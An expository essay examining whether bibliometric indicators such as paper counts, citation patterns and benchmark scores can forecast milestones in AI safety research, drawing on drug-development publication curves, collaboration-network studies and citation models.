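# Can bibliometric indicators forecast progress in AI safety research?

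## Indicators, milestones and how a forecast is scored

A bibliometric indicator is a number computed from the research literature, such as how many papers on a topic appear in a year or how often later papers cite them. Governments, funders and companies use these numbers to judge how active a field is, and some also use them to forecast its progress. They reason that a field will produce many papers before it achieves something important. Whether this holds for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) matters to the people who fund it, because they would like to know what it will deliver and when.

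*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) describes AI safety as mainly technical research to identify and avoid unintended behaviour in AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) similarly describes it as work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The field is divided into research agendas, each with a shared goal and methods. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model, which on inspection is millions or billions of numbers. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the particular internal features and computations behind a behaviour. Safety evaluations test whether a model can or will do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack, and developers use the results when deciding whether to release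 it. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs to mislead it. A classic attack puts a few small stickers on a stop sign so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit sign.

Interest in predicting discoveries is much older than AI safety research. Scientists choosing a field, funding agencies, hiring committees and the taxpayers who pay for much of the research would all benefit from such predictions (University of Colorado Boulder, 2017). Intelligence services also want to avoid surprise. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, made one large attempt with *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, a programme that ran until 2017. Its founding hypothesis was that an emerging technology leaves visible traces in papers and patents, so software could find it faster than overworked experts.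 *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by the programme's first manager, reports that the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to measure how good the forecasts were.

### The three indicators

The simplest indicator is the number of papers published per year. A raw count can mislead because the whole field of AI is growing. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 accepted papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic whose count rose eightfold over those years kept about the same share of the total. Analysts often prefer to track that share. AI safety has grown on both measures, and its count rose from 34 accepted papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026).

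A citation is a reference from one paper to an earlier one. Analysts count citations as a rough measure of attention. They also use them to group papers that cite one another heavily into clusters, which stand in for topics without anyone having to choose keywords. Klavans and colleagues sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 such clusters. But citations take time to accumulate. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) assembled 98,000 recent AI papers, and the average paper had fewer than six citations one year after it appeared.

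Researchers publish benchmark scores in papers, but the scores are not strictly bibliometric. A benchmark is a standard test run on many models so that their scores can be compared. In *Measuring AI Development*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended reading benchmark scores alongside paper counts to check whether rapid growth in research brings real improvement in performance. A benchmark becomes less useful for this purpose over time. Casper and Mindermann describe a regular cycle in which researchers introduce a benchmark, raise scores on it, game it and saturate it. Once it is saturated, the best models all score near the ceiling and the test no longer separates them.

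The raw data come from Scopus and Web of Science, which are commercial databases of publications and their references, and from OpenAlex, which is an open one. They also come from arXiv, a server where AI researchers post papers, often before peer review, and from the proceedings of major conferences, where AI researchers publish more of their leading work than in journals. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) uses a merged collection of more than 259 million publications, but that collection underrepresents research in Chinese and cannot include work that organisations keep unpublished. The second gap is serious because private companies do much of the research in this field.

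### From a count to a milestone

Using one of these indicators to forecast a useful result requires three inferences, any of which can fail: from the indicator to research effort, from effort to knowledge, and from knowledge to the milestone.

Inferring research effort from an indicator requires someone to decide which papers belong to the field. Toner and Acharya called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", and their own procedure supports that description. A keyword search gave them 42 candidate clusters of papers, which they cut to 13 by reading titles and then to eight by reading samples of abstracts. They found interpretability much harder to judge than robustness, and left out one cluster on language models although some of its papers examined how such models represent language. Other analysts could have kept that cluster, which would have changed the shape of the chart of interpretability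 research even though the research itself was the same.

Research effort can also increase without producing much knowledge. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, counts a topic as a success if its annual paper count triples within three years and reaches 100. He concedes that a topic that is merely fashionable can pass this test, since it measures only growth in the literature.

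Safety methods can also exist without being widely used. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they attribute the failure to weak incentives and accountability. They describe the science on AI-generated child abuse material as comparatively mature, with adoption as the bottleneck. Someone forecasting from the literature could have correctly predicted the arrival of those methods and still been wrong about when the harm would decline.

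Benchmark scores come later in this chain than paper counts because they measure what a method achieves, not how many people worked on it. But Casper and Mindermann report consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what the agents do reliably in real use.

The most important distinction below is between activity milestones and result milestones. An activity milestone is a stated level of research effort, while a result milestone is a stated finding or working method that outsiders can check. Mechanistic interpretability has one of each for 2027. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on it in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025 at the five conferences they studied, and projected that the number could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. Anyone with the proceedings will be able to check whether the field reaches this activity milestone. For the result milestone, Gülen (2025)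 reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had used the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* to set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027.

Anthropic's goal is a target rather than a prediction, and an outsider could not yet score it as reported. Somebody would first have to define what counts as a problem, how many are "most", and who plants the problems for the detector to find. More importantly, either milestone could be met without the other. Five hundred papers could appear in 2027 without any of them presenting a reliable detector, or a single laboratory could build the detector and publish very little.

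### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an analyst follows 200 research topics, flags the ones that look likely to grow quickly, and checks three years later which topics did. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Took off | Did not take off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

An analyst might flag 30 of 200 topics as likely to take off and later find that 20 of the 200 did, including 12 of the flagged ones. The base rate is the share of all topics that took off, 20 in 200, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged topics that took off, 12 in 30, or 40%. Recall is how many of the topics that took off had been flagged, 12 in 20, or 60%. Precision and recall tend to trade off. An analyst who flagged all 200 topics would have perfect recall, but precision would drop to the base rate.

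Accuracy is a poor guide when the event is rare. Our analyst made 174 correct calls out of 200, or 87%, but someone who flagged nothing would have made 180. Precision also means little unless it is compared with the base rate. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's public data service ETO, reports that the service's original model for predicting fast-growing clusters had a precision of about 10%. Just under 9% of all clusters grew that fast, so a flag from the model added almost no information.

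Even the base rate depends on the comparison group. Gracia tested his own company's topic detector, which picked 20 topics a year for six years. Making those 120 picks at random from every topic in the database would have given 1.8 successes, while making them at random from the detector's shortlist of candidates would have given 26.7. A detector with 27 successes would thus be fifteen times better than chance by the first comparison but no better than chance by the second. Gracia uses the second, stricter comparison, which is the right one for testing whether the ranking itself adds anything.

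Klavans and colleagues took their standard for a good enough forecast from weather forecasting. They report that forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three and miss about half the storms that occur. To combine the two kinds of error, they used the critical success index, which divides the number of correct flags by the total number of correct flags, false alarms and misses. The storm forecasters score 25%, and the invented analyst scores 12/(12 + 18 + 8), or 32%. However, flagging everything earns a score equal to the base rate, so in a group where a third of topics take off, a forecaster with no skill could score above 25%.

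Forecasts that give a probability or an amount, rather than a yes or no, also need to be calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Amounts are well calibrated if the predicted sizes are right, and a forecast can rank topics sensibly and still get the sizes wrong. Ajith and colleagues tried to predict how the shares of 202 AI topics would change from one year to the next. Forecasts based on each topic's recent citations had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual changes, the best of any method they tried, which made them useful for predicting which topics would gain on others. But they predicted the sizes of the changes very badly, with an R² of −2.37. R² is one minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared error from predicting the true average change for every topic, so the citation forecasts had more than three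 times the squared error of using that average.

### Backtests, sealed forecasts and timing

To avoid waiting three years for a result, most researchers run a backtest. They choose a past date, apply their rule to data from before it, and compare the forecast with what happened next. Knowledge of the outcome can leak into the test. Klavans and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they built their clusters partly from citations made after the supposed forecast date. Databases also add old papers late, so today's record of 2015 differs from the one an analyst had in 2015.

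A subtler leak comes from what researchers remember about the test period. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds of their warning rule on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested it on 2023 to 2025. But they developed the rule by studying five past surges, two of which, large language models and an image technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, took off during the test years. Their choice of what to measure therefore drew on the test period, even though the thresholds did not. They acknowledge that their backtest is no substitute for a real forecast, and they published a list of topics for 2026 to 2028 that others can check.

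Gracia goes further by fixing the date, the pool of candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance before the outcome can be known. He then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that nobody can alter it later without detection. He has done this for six lists, with results due in 2029 and 2030. Until then, his evidence is also a backtest, from a detector whose workings he keeps secret. He did measure the effect of choosing methods in hindsight. Picking the best combination after seeing the scores gave 88 successes, against 82 when he ran the same procedure blind.

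An indicator also has to change early enough to be useful. A leading indicator changes before the event it is supposed to predict, and a lagging one changes afterwards. The same series can lead one event and lag another. *Emerging technologies* (2010) argues that governments should monitor publications and grant proposals because these capture a technology early in its development. But papers still come after the discoveries they report. Probasco and Schoeberl showed six experts a selection of active AI research clusters, and the experts noticed that it did not include large language models. These were missing partly because of how Probasco and Schoeberl had chosen the clusters and partly because papers take time to accumulate.

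That episode is a reason to hold any indicator to a higher standard than chance. It should beat both the base rate and a simple trend line, which extends recent growth at the same pace. Beating a trend line is harder than it sounds. In the test by Ajith and colleagues, a trend line reached an R² of 0.15, and the best of the more complex methods, which used authors' citation records, reached 0.17. An indicator should also beat the judgement of informed people, or at least improve it. Probasco and Schoeberl note that past technology forecasts have generally done better when they combined data with human judgement, so an indicator that is less accurate than experts may still be useful if it helps them forecast better.

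## Publication growth curves and the dates of past milestones

Drug development offers the closest historical test of whether growth in a literature comes before a result. Its milestone is approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public, dated decision made by an outside body. In *Timelines of translational science*, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) traced the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014 back to the research behind each one.

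Most of these drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. McNamee and colleagues identified a target for 121 of the drugs, searched for each target in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and counted the papers by year. For 102 of those drugs, the running total of papers on the target followed an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. From each curve they calculated an initiation point, where rapid growth begins, and an established point, where it ends.

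The median target reached its initiation point in 1974 and the established point came a median of 25 years later. The first clinical trial came 28 or 29 years after initiation, and approval came 36 years after it. The FDA approved none of the 102 drugs before its target reached the established point. For about seven in ten, the first trial also came after that point. Those drugs spent an average of 8.5 years in trials, compared with 11.5 years for drugs whose trials began earlier. McNamee and colleagues valued the three years saved at $100 million to $200 million per drug.

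The intervals are long partly because they are measured from an early starting date. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, acts on a protein that researchers discovered in the mid-1980s, but its literature began to grow rapidly in 1976, when geneticists were still looking for the region of DNA responsible for the disease. Eder and colleagues had earlier dated a similar group of drugs from the first publications about their targets or lead compounds, and found a median of 22 years to approval. McNamee and colleagues calculated initiation points that fell about 12 years before those publications. Applying the 36-year figure to another field requires choosing the starting date in the same way.

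### How the model dates a field

The S-curve describes the logarithm of the paper count. On a logarithmic scale every tenfold increase covers the same distance, so going from 10 papers to 100 counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Let N be the number of papers so far, L the number the literature will eventually reach, r a growth constant and t₀ the date at the middle of the curve. The model is then:

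log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Dividing both sides by log L gives s, the share of its final height that the curve has reached. The slope of s is r·s(1 − s), so the curve is steepest at the halfway mark. Its acceleration, the second derivative, is r²·s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). McNamee and colleagues define the initiation point as the moment of greatest acceleration and the established point as the moment of greatest deceleration. Both occur where the derivative of the acceleration is zero, which gives 1 − 6s + 6s² = 0, so s = 0.211 or s = 0.789. A literature therefore reaches its initiation point at 21% of its final logarithmic height and its established point at 79%.

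Solving the model for time puts the two points at t₀ ± 1.317/r, about 2.63/r apart. This matches the dates in the paper's methods section, t₀ ± acosh(2)/r, because the inverse hyperbolic cosine of 2 is about 1.317. The median gap of 25 years implies a growth constant r of about 0.105 per year.

Suppose a literature with that growth constant will end up with 10,000 papers:

| Stage | Share of final log height | Papers so far | Papers per year | Years since initiation |
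|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation point | 21% | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 50% | 100 | 24 | 12.5 |
| Established point | 79% | 1,430 | 230 | 25 |
| Peak in yearly output | 90% | 4,100 | 350 | 34 |

The initiation date depends on about seven papers, so a search that missed a few relevant papers or included a few irrelevant ones could move it by years. McNamee and colleagues found the early record "often very messy" and dropped any early papers that came before a gap in publication.

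"Established" is also a misleading name. At that point researchers have written only 14% of the papers they will eventually write, and yearly output keeps rising for almost nine more years. The percentage growth of the running total has fallen back to two-thirds of its maximum, the same rate as at the initiation point, but someone following papers per year would notice nothing special.

McNamee and colleagues chose the logistic function over another S-shaped curve, the exponentiated Gompertz function, even though the latter fitted their data slightly better. They preferred the logistic because its initiation dates usually matched the advances that later review articles singled out. That is a sensible choice for writing history, but a forecaster would have to choose a curve before anyone had written those reviews.

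### From a historical pattern to a forecast

The established point came before the approval of all 102 drugs, but the sample included only drugs that had succeeded. As a predictor of approval, the point therefore had perfect recall but unknown precision. Measuring precision would require a list of all the targets that had passed the point by some date, including those that never led to a drug. McNamee and colleagues did not have such a list, and they say they do not know how many failures were due to immature science. They also warn that maturity is not enough for success. Some targets resist drugs for chemical reasons, and ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes, have never yielded a treatment.

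Perfect recall may also have been easy. Of the 102 drugs, 91 had targets whose literature began growing rapidly before 1985, and the typical target became established around 2000, a decade before the first approval in the sample. If most well-studied proteins have literatures that old, nearly all of them would have passed the established point by 2010, whether or not a drug followed.

The drugs left out of the count are a bigger problem. Nineteen had a known target whose literature did not fit the S-curve, and McNamee and colleagues did not analyse them further. In a later study from the same research centre, *Government as the First Investor in Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2020) extended the sample to the 356 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019. They identified 218 targets, of which 159 fitted the curve. They too found no approval before the established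 point, among 232 drugs. But they explain that some of the other 59 targets had literatures that were still growing exponentially, "consistent with an immature technology". Targets were listed only if they had an approved drug, so the FDA approved some drugs while the literature on their targets looked immature, and the model excluded those drugs. In all, 105 drugs had a known target but no usable curve, and Cleary and colleagues do not say how many of these had targets with immature-looking literatures.

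The difference in trial length may have a simpler explanation, because all the approvals in the first study fell within five years. If a drug was approved in 2012 and its target became established in 2000, trials that began before the target was established lasted more than twelve years, and trials that began afterwards lasted less, whatever the state of the science. Some of the three-year gap probably comes from this arithmetic. Cleary and colleagues found a similar gap, a median of 11 years against 8, but they also sampled only drugs approved in a fixed period. A fairer test would follow every drug that entered trials in a given year, including the failures.

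Even if the rule is sound, it is hard to apply at the time, because the established point depends on L, the number of papers the literature will eventually reach. For example, two fields could each have 1,430 papers and be growing equally fast today. If one will end with 10,000 papers, it is at its established point now, while a field that will end with 100,000 will reach that point at about 8,800 papers, some 13 years from now. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to notice that annual growth is falling by about one percentage point a year in the first field and by a quarter of a point in the second, and yearly counts are usually too noisy for that. If a literature is still growing exponentially, as the interpretability literature has been, the model gives no established point at all.

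McNamee and colleagues write that they "have not explored the predictability" of the model, and that their data do not show that immature science causes clinical failure. They suggest that publication keeps accelerating while new questions keep appearing and slows as researchers answer them, so the slowdown could mark the time when the biology is no longer too complex to work with. That is plausible, but publication can also slow because funding runs out or researchers move to a more fashionable topic.

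### The companion studies

The same group applied the model to several other classes of drug. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) examined 138 cancer drugs, a different set from the 138 above. It used 16 broad areas of research, such as monoclonal antibodies and oncogenes, instead of individual targets, and 13 of the areas fitted the curve.

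The results depended on how researchers had found the drug. For targeted drugs, chemists start from a known molecule and look for something that acts on it. Biologics are proteins such as antibodies, and their developers also rely on prior knowledge of the biology. Of the 73 drugs in these two classes, the FDA approved 10 before the established point. Phenotypic drugs come from testing substances on cells or animals and keeping whatever works, often without knowing why. The FDA approved 44 of the 65 phenotypic drugs before the established point. This is some of the best evidence that the model captures something real, because it works only where a discovery needs accumulated understanding. It also limits the rule, since a forecast from the growth curve will miss a working method that someone finds by chance.

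Despite the ten exceptions, Cleary and colleagues later wrote that approval of cancer drugs had come "uniformly" after the threshold. In the cancer study itself, one in seven targeted or biologic drugs was approved before it. Field size may explain part of the difference from the target studies. "Oncogenes" covers far more papers than any single protein, and a drug can come from a mature part of a field that is young as a whole. Nobody has a rule for how large the field should be.

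McNamee and Ledley also compared the number of papers on cancer with the number of cancer drugs. Yearly papers rose with spending by the US National Cancer Institute (correlation 0.92), so paper counts were a good measure of effort. But between 1950 and 1985 researchers published more than 700,000 papers on cancer, and the running total had no significant relation to yearly drug approvals (R² = 0.06). A forecast made in 1975 that approvals would rise in proportion to papers would therefore have been wrong for at least a decade. From 1986 to 2012 the two rose together (R² = 0.59), though any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will correlate.

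McNamee and Ledley consider whether causation could run the other way, with progress towards an approved drug slowing publication. This might happen, for instance, if a promising compound drew attention away from open questions. They answer that approvals of phenotypic drugs did not coincide with a slowdown, so approval alone cannot cause one. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, since work on targeted drugs might affect the literature on their targets in ways that work on phenotypic drugs does not.

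*Landscape of innovation for cardiovascular pharmaceuticals* (Beierlein, McNamee and colleagues, 2017) studied all 168 approved drugs for heart disease and found an average of 30.8 years between initiation and the established point. The intervals vary between studies. The median time from initiation to approval was 36 years in the study of 2010–2014 approvals and 44 years in the study of the whole decade, although the second sample includes the years of the first. Cleary and colleagues used updated search terms and a longer approval window, and either could have contributed to the increase. They also found a median of 17 years between the established point and approval, so passing that point is little help in predicting when a drug will arrive.

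Oligonucleotide drugs come closest to a test of the model on events that had not yet happened. These short synthetic strands of DNA or RNA building blocks change how much of a protein the body makes. Researchers first proposed them in the 1980s, and companies spent billions of dollars on hundreds of clinical trials without a successful product, according to Medical Xpress's *Thirty years of innovation pays off as oligonucleotide therapeutics come to market* (2018). Beierlein, McNamee and Ledley (2017), in *As Technologies for Nucleotide Therapeutics Mature, Products Emerge*, found that the recently approved drugs used technologies past the established point, as did most of those in phase 3, the last stage of trials before approval. MicroRNA drugs and some newer gene targets had not reached that point and had yielded no products. The researchers concluded that many of the technologies were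 mature enough for drug development.

Later approvals are consistent with that judgement. *2025 FDA TIDES (Peptides and Oligonucleotides) Harvest* reports that the FDA had approved 24 oligonucleotide drugs by the end of 2025, including eight since 2018 that work by RNA interference. But the earlier paper gave no number or date that could be checked against the outcome, and the drugs already in phase 3 trials were a good reason to expect approvals. To be useful for forecasting, the publication curve would have had to add to what an analyst could learn from a list of current trials.

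None of the companion studies made a dated forecast and later checked it. McNamee and Ledley suggested that genomics, immunotherapy and perhaps gene therapy might supply the next wave of cancer drugs, and thought systems biology and synthetic biology less likely to do so. However, they gave no deadline, and immunotherapy already had approved drugs. They also acknowledged that their method cannot predict when exponential growth will slow. Ledley's research centre later found that mRNA technology had "only recently reached an established point", according to a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2021). This would have been an impressive and useful forecast in 2019, but by April 2021 millions of people had already had an mRNA vaccine.

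The group's advice to investors has the same limitation. McNamee and Ledley cite their earlier finding that investors put more than $5 billion into gene therapy companies before 2012, mostly for technologies that had not reached the midpoint of their curves, and that none of the investments led to a product. They advise investors to match investment to a technology's maturity. This explains past losses well, but investors at the time could not have known where the midpoint was.

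A team outside the group got a less favourable result. In *The life-cycles of skin replacement technologies*, Climov, Panayi and colleagues (2020) applied the model to products that replace skin after burns and other injuries. The largest category is scaffolds for the patient's own tissue to grow on, made from collagen or from tissue stripped of its cells. Research on these scaffolds took off in 1966 and became established in 2010. By then, companies had developed 37 of the 49 products in the category, the first of which received FDA clearance in 1994. Climov and colleagues conclude that publication counts may not be a good marker of success in their industry.

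The likely reason is that the milestones require different standards of proof. Of these products, 22 needed no FDA approval before sale, and for another 26 the manufacturers only had to show that the product was as safe and effective as one already on the market. For a new drug, they have to prove in trials that it works. Products can pass an easier test earlier in the growth of the related literature, so we can't assume that a lag measured on drug approvals applies to a milestone with a different standard.

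### When researchers become connected

Growth curves count every paper equally, regardless of who wrote it. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied collaboration instead. They mapped each field as a network, with a line between any two authors who have written a paper together. Early on, the network consists of small separate groups. As collaborations accumulate, these groups join until most authors belong to one connected component, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people.

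Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret this as the moment when a topic becomes a field, because people from different groups can work together only once they share questions, concepts and methods. They suggest policymakers could use it as a signal. It is a more demanding indicator than a paper count, since a thousand papers by groups that never work together would not trigger it.

The network becomes connected because the number of links grows faster than the number of authors. If the number of authors increases by some factor, the number of links increases by that factor raised to a power α. In quantum computing α was 1.22, so when the number of authors grew tenfold, links grew almost 17-fold and the average author had about 1.7 times as many collaborators. If α is 1, the average author's number of collaborators stays the same as the field grows.

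Bettencourt and Kaiser studied nine fields, and all of them made the transition:

| Field | Years covered | Authors in total | Authors at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1988–2011 | 66,629 | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1960–2005 | 14,620 | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1981–2005 | 3,410 | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2011 | 4,190 | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 7,518 | 171 |
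| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 2,292 | 228 |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 25,022 | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1990–2010 | 333,990 | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 1974–2009 | 36,984 | 6,285 |

The "universal" in the title refers to how the fields behave near the transition. Bettencourt and Kaiser compare the fields to liquids, which boil at different temperatures but approach boiling in the same way. Using the mathematics physicists apply to such changes, they found that one set of constants described all nine fields reasonably well, although the data near the transition were noisy. The constants suggest that the groups first join in something like a chain, with a few weak links between each tight cluster and the next.

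To predict when a field will become connected, a forecaster needs to know the threshold, which varies between fields. Sustainability science needed about 350 times as many authors as H5N1 research before it became connected. The average number of collaborators per author at the transition also ranged from 1.65 to 4.01 across fields. The growth formula doesn't help much in advance either, because it fits mature networks extremely well but underestimates the number of links in the small, young networks a forecaster would be watching. The method can recognise that a field has formed, which may be useful since this tends to happen early, but nobody has shown that it can predict when a field will form.

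A field can also form before anyone confirms its central idea. Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects in space left over from the early universe, and string theory holds that particles are tiny vibrating strings. Both communities passed the transition, but by 2005, when the data for both end, nobody had confirmed either idea by observation. Researchers in each field shared concepts and techniques, so they could collaborate productively on theory without knowing whether it described the world.

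Cold fusion is the contrasting case. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a simple apparatus. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment and a surge of papers followed, but no one could reproduce the effect reliably, and most physicists soon rejected it. Judged by its paper count in 1990, cold fusion would have looked like one of the most promising topics in science. Bettencourt and Kaiser report that in their earlier work with Jasleen Kaur, it was the only field whose α was consistent with 1. In nearly every other field, authors gained collaborators as the number of authors grew, but in cold fusion they did not.

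This result suggests that the structure of a literature could help identify a false surge that is not apparent from its size. But it is a single case, and the field's failure may have shaped the network. Once replications failed, many researchers left and those who remained had few newcomers to work with, so one would expect little new collaboration. Testing whether the network could have provided an early warning would require calculating α using only the papers available in the first year or two, and doing the same for young fields that went on to succeed.

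## What citation patterns have predicted

Citations show whose results other researchers take up. If a discovery is moving towards practical use, the mix of papers citing it might change before anyone uses it. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, built at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), that predicts whether a clinical trial or treatment guideline will later cite a given paper.

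### From early citations to clinical trials

The model uses 22 facts about each paper. One is how many citations it receives per year. Six come from the subject headings that indexers at the National Library of Medicine assign to it, and show how far the paper concerns humans, animals, or molecules and cells, and whether it deals with a disease, a treatment or diagnostic method, or a drug or other chemical. The other 15 summarise the same headings for the papers that cite it. Hutchins and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 papers and tested it on 100,000 others, all published between 1994 and 2009.

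Using citations from only the first two years after publication, the model correctly predicted whether a paper would receive a clinical citation 84% of the time. Hutchins and colleagues compare this with 19% "by chance", which seems to be the share of papers that later received one. If so, always predicting "no" would have been right 81% of the time.

The F1 score is more informative than the accuracy because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The model scored 0.56, and flagging every paper would have scored about 0.32. If the accuracy and the F1 score come from the same cut-off, about 59% of the flagged papers received a clinical citation, three times the base rate, and the model caught about 54% of all the papers that received one. That is a strong result for two years of data. Using all the citations available at the time of the analysis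 raised the F1 score to 0.68, and most of the useful information was available by about the seventh year.

Hutchins and colleagues also compared the model with 985 expert ratings of how likely a paper's results were to improve human health. The model predicted clinical citations better than the ratings did, with an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.52. They advise caution about this comparison because nobody had asked the experts to predict citations.

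Where citations come from matters more than how many there are. Papers with between 30 and 100 citations had a roughly even chance of receiving a clinical citation, but 15% of papers with only eight citations also received one. When the model used only the six facts about a paper's own subject, its F1 score was 0.36.

Hutchins and colleagues then altered the citations of 14,789 papers to see how the forecasts changed. These papers' estimated chance of a clinical citation had risen from 25% to an average of 56% during their third year. When the researchers replaced that year's citations with the same number from purely molecular or cellular research, the estimate fell by two points instead of rising by 31. Replacing them with citations from human studies of diseases, treatments and drugs raised it by more than the real citations had. This explains how the model works, but it can't show that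 such citations cause a discovery to reach the clinic.

Text may predict a paper's impact better than citations do. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* tested predictions on 43.3 million papers and found that citations only moderately predicted whether a paper would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. Models that also used the words of titles and abstracts did much better.

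A clinical citation means that a trial or guideline cited the paper. It doesn't mean that the research led to a cure, and many trials fail. Hutchins and colleagues checked whether trials citing the highest-scoring papers were more likely to report positive results or lead to the next phase of testing than trials citing the lowest-scoring ones. The difference was only about 5%. The model also gave its lowest score to four papers on circadian rhythms that led to the 2017 Nobel Prize in medicine, none of which had been cited by a trial or guideline in 33 years.

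AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the clinical trial, which indexes label as a publication type and which marks a step towards use. To train a similar forecast, someone would first have to choose an equivalent, such as citation in the safety documents that companies publish with new models.

### How one paper's citations grow and fade

The NIH model finds patterns without explaining why citations accumulate. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) proposes three factors that drive citations. Highly cited papers are more visible, so they attract more citations. Papers age as later work absorbs their ideas. They also differ in "fitness", which is how strongly other researchers respond to them. In their model, the chance of a new citation at any moment is proportional to the product of fitness, citations so far and an ageing factor.

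This leads to a formula for the citations c that a paper has received by time t:

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ)/σ

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes, and m, set at 30, is the average number of references in a new paper. Each paper has its own λ (fitness), μ (how soon its citations arrive) and σ (how slowly they fade). Because Φ eventually reaches 1, a paper's lifetime citation total is m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on its fitness. A fitness of 1 gives about 52 citations, 2 gives about 192 and 3 gives about 573.

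Early citation counts can therefore be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared papers with a fitness of about 1 from three very different journals. The papers' citation totals differed at first but had largely converged by year 20, whereas totals diverged among papers with equal counts after two years. However, fitness is estimated by fitting the curve to a paper's citations, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

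To test the model as a forecast, they fitted it to the first five years of citations for physics papers published in the 1960s. Twenty-five years later, 93.5% of the papers had citation totals within the predicted range. That range extended about two standard deviations either way, which would cover 95% of cases if the errors followed a normal distribution. The ranges were therefore well calibrated, though they may still have been wide. Logistic and Gompertz curves did much worse, underestimating citations for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

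*Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"* (Guo and Suo, 2014) argued that the derivation of Wang and colleagues' model contains a mathematical error, and that the corrected version predicts an absurd lifetime total of zero citations. If so, the error would undermine the model's explanation of citation patterns more than its forecasts, which Wang and colleagues checked against real citations. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) later found that the model predicted long-term citations remarkably well for two classes of paper. It also pointed out that people cite papers partly for the reputation of the author or journal, which no such model can describe.

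The model can forecast how much attention a known paper will keep receiving, unless something outside the paper's own history intervenes. Wang and colleagues give two examples of citation surges it misses, both of which followed a breakthrough. Older papers on superconductivity gained a burst of citations after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Citations to the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi rose sharply four decades after they published their work on random networks, when network science emerged as a field.

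### Papers ignored for years

Bibliometricians call a paper that is recognized late a Sleeping Beauty, a term coined by Anthony van Raan. He described these papers by how long they sleep, how few citations they receive in that time, and how many they receive in the first years after waking. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) explains that citation models cannot predict them because, in all of these models, a paper either starts gathering citations early or never gathers many.

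Sleeping beauties, papers that attract little notice for years and then a burst of citations, are rare. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance of becoming one at about one in a thousand for a paper with few or no citations in its first five years. The figure depends on the thresholds used for sleeping and waking, and the study counted only bursts in the five years right after the sleep.

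A forecaster who ignored every such paper would therefore lose almost no accuracy, though the loss in value could be much larger. Wang and colleagues found that early and late citations correlate for most papers, but that this breaks down for the papers that are eventually cited most. Early citations are thus least reliable for the papers a funder would most like to find. Wang and colleagues suggest that the further a discovery departs from accepted ideas, the longer other researchers take to appreciate it.

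### Slower turnover in large fields

Recognition may also come more slowly as a field grows. Johan Chu and James Evans argued this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), which analysed 90 million papers across many fields. They found that as the amount of research increased, new papers penetrated their field less, judging by their relative citations. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with over fifty years in the field, describes the result as ossification, in which more papers make established ideas harder to challenge. According to the essay, the number of papers in most disciplines has grown about 16-fold in fifty years.

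Researchers in a large field can't read everything, so they may fall back on the papers they already know. That would strengthen the advantage that highly cited work has in the model of Wang and colleagues. But a comparison of this kind can't establish that size causes entrenchment. A field may have grown large because its central ideas were good, which would also give people reason to keep citing them.

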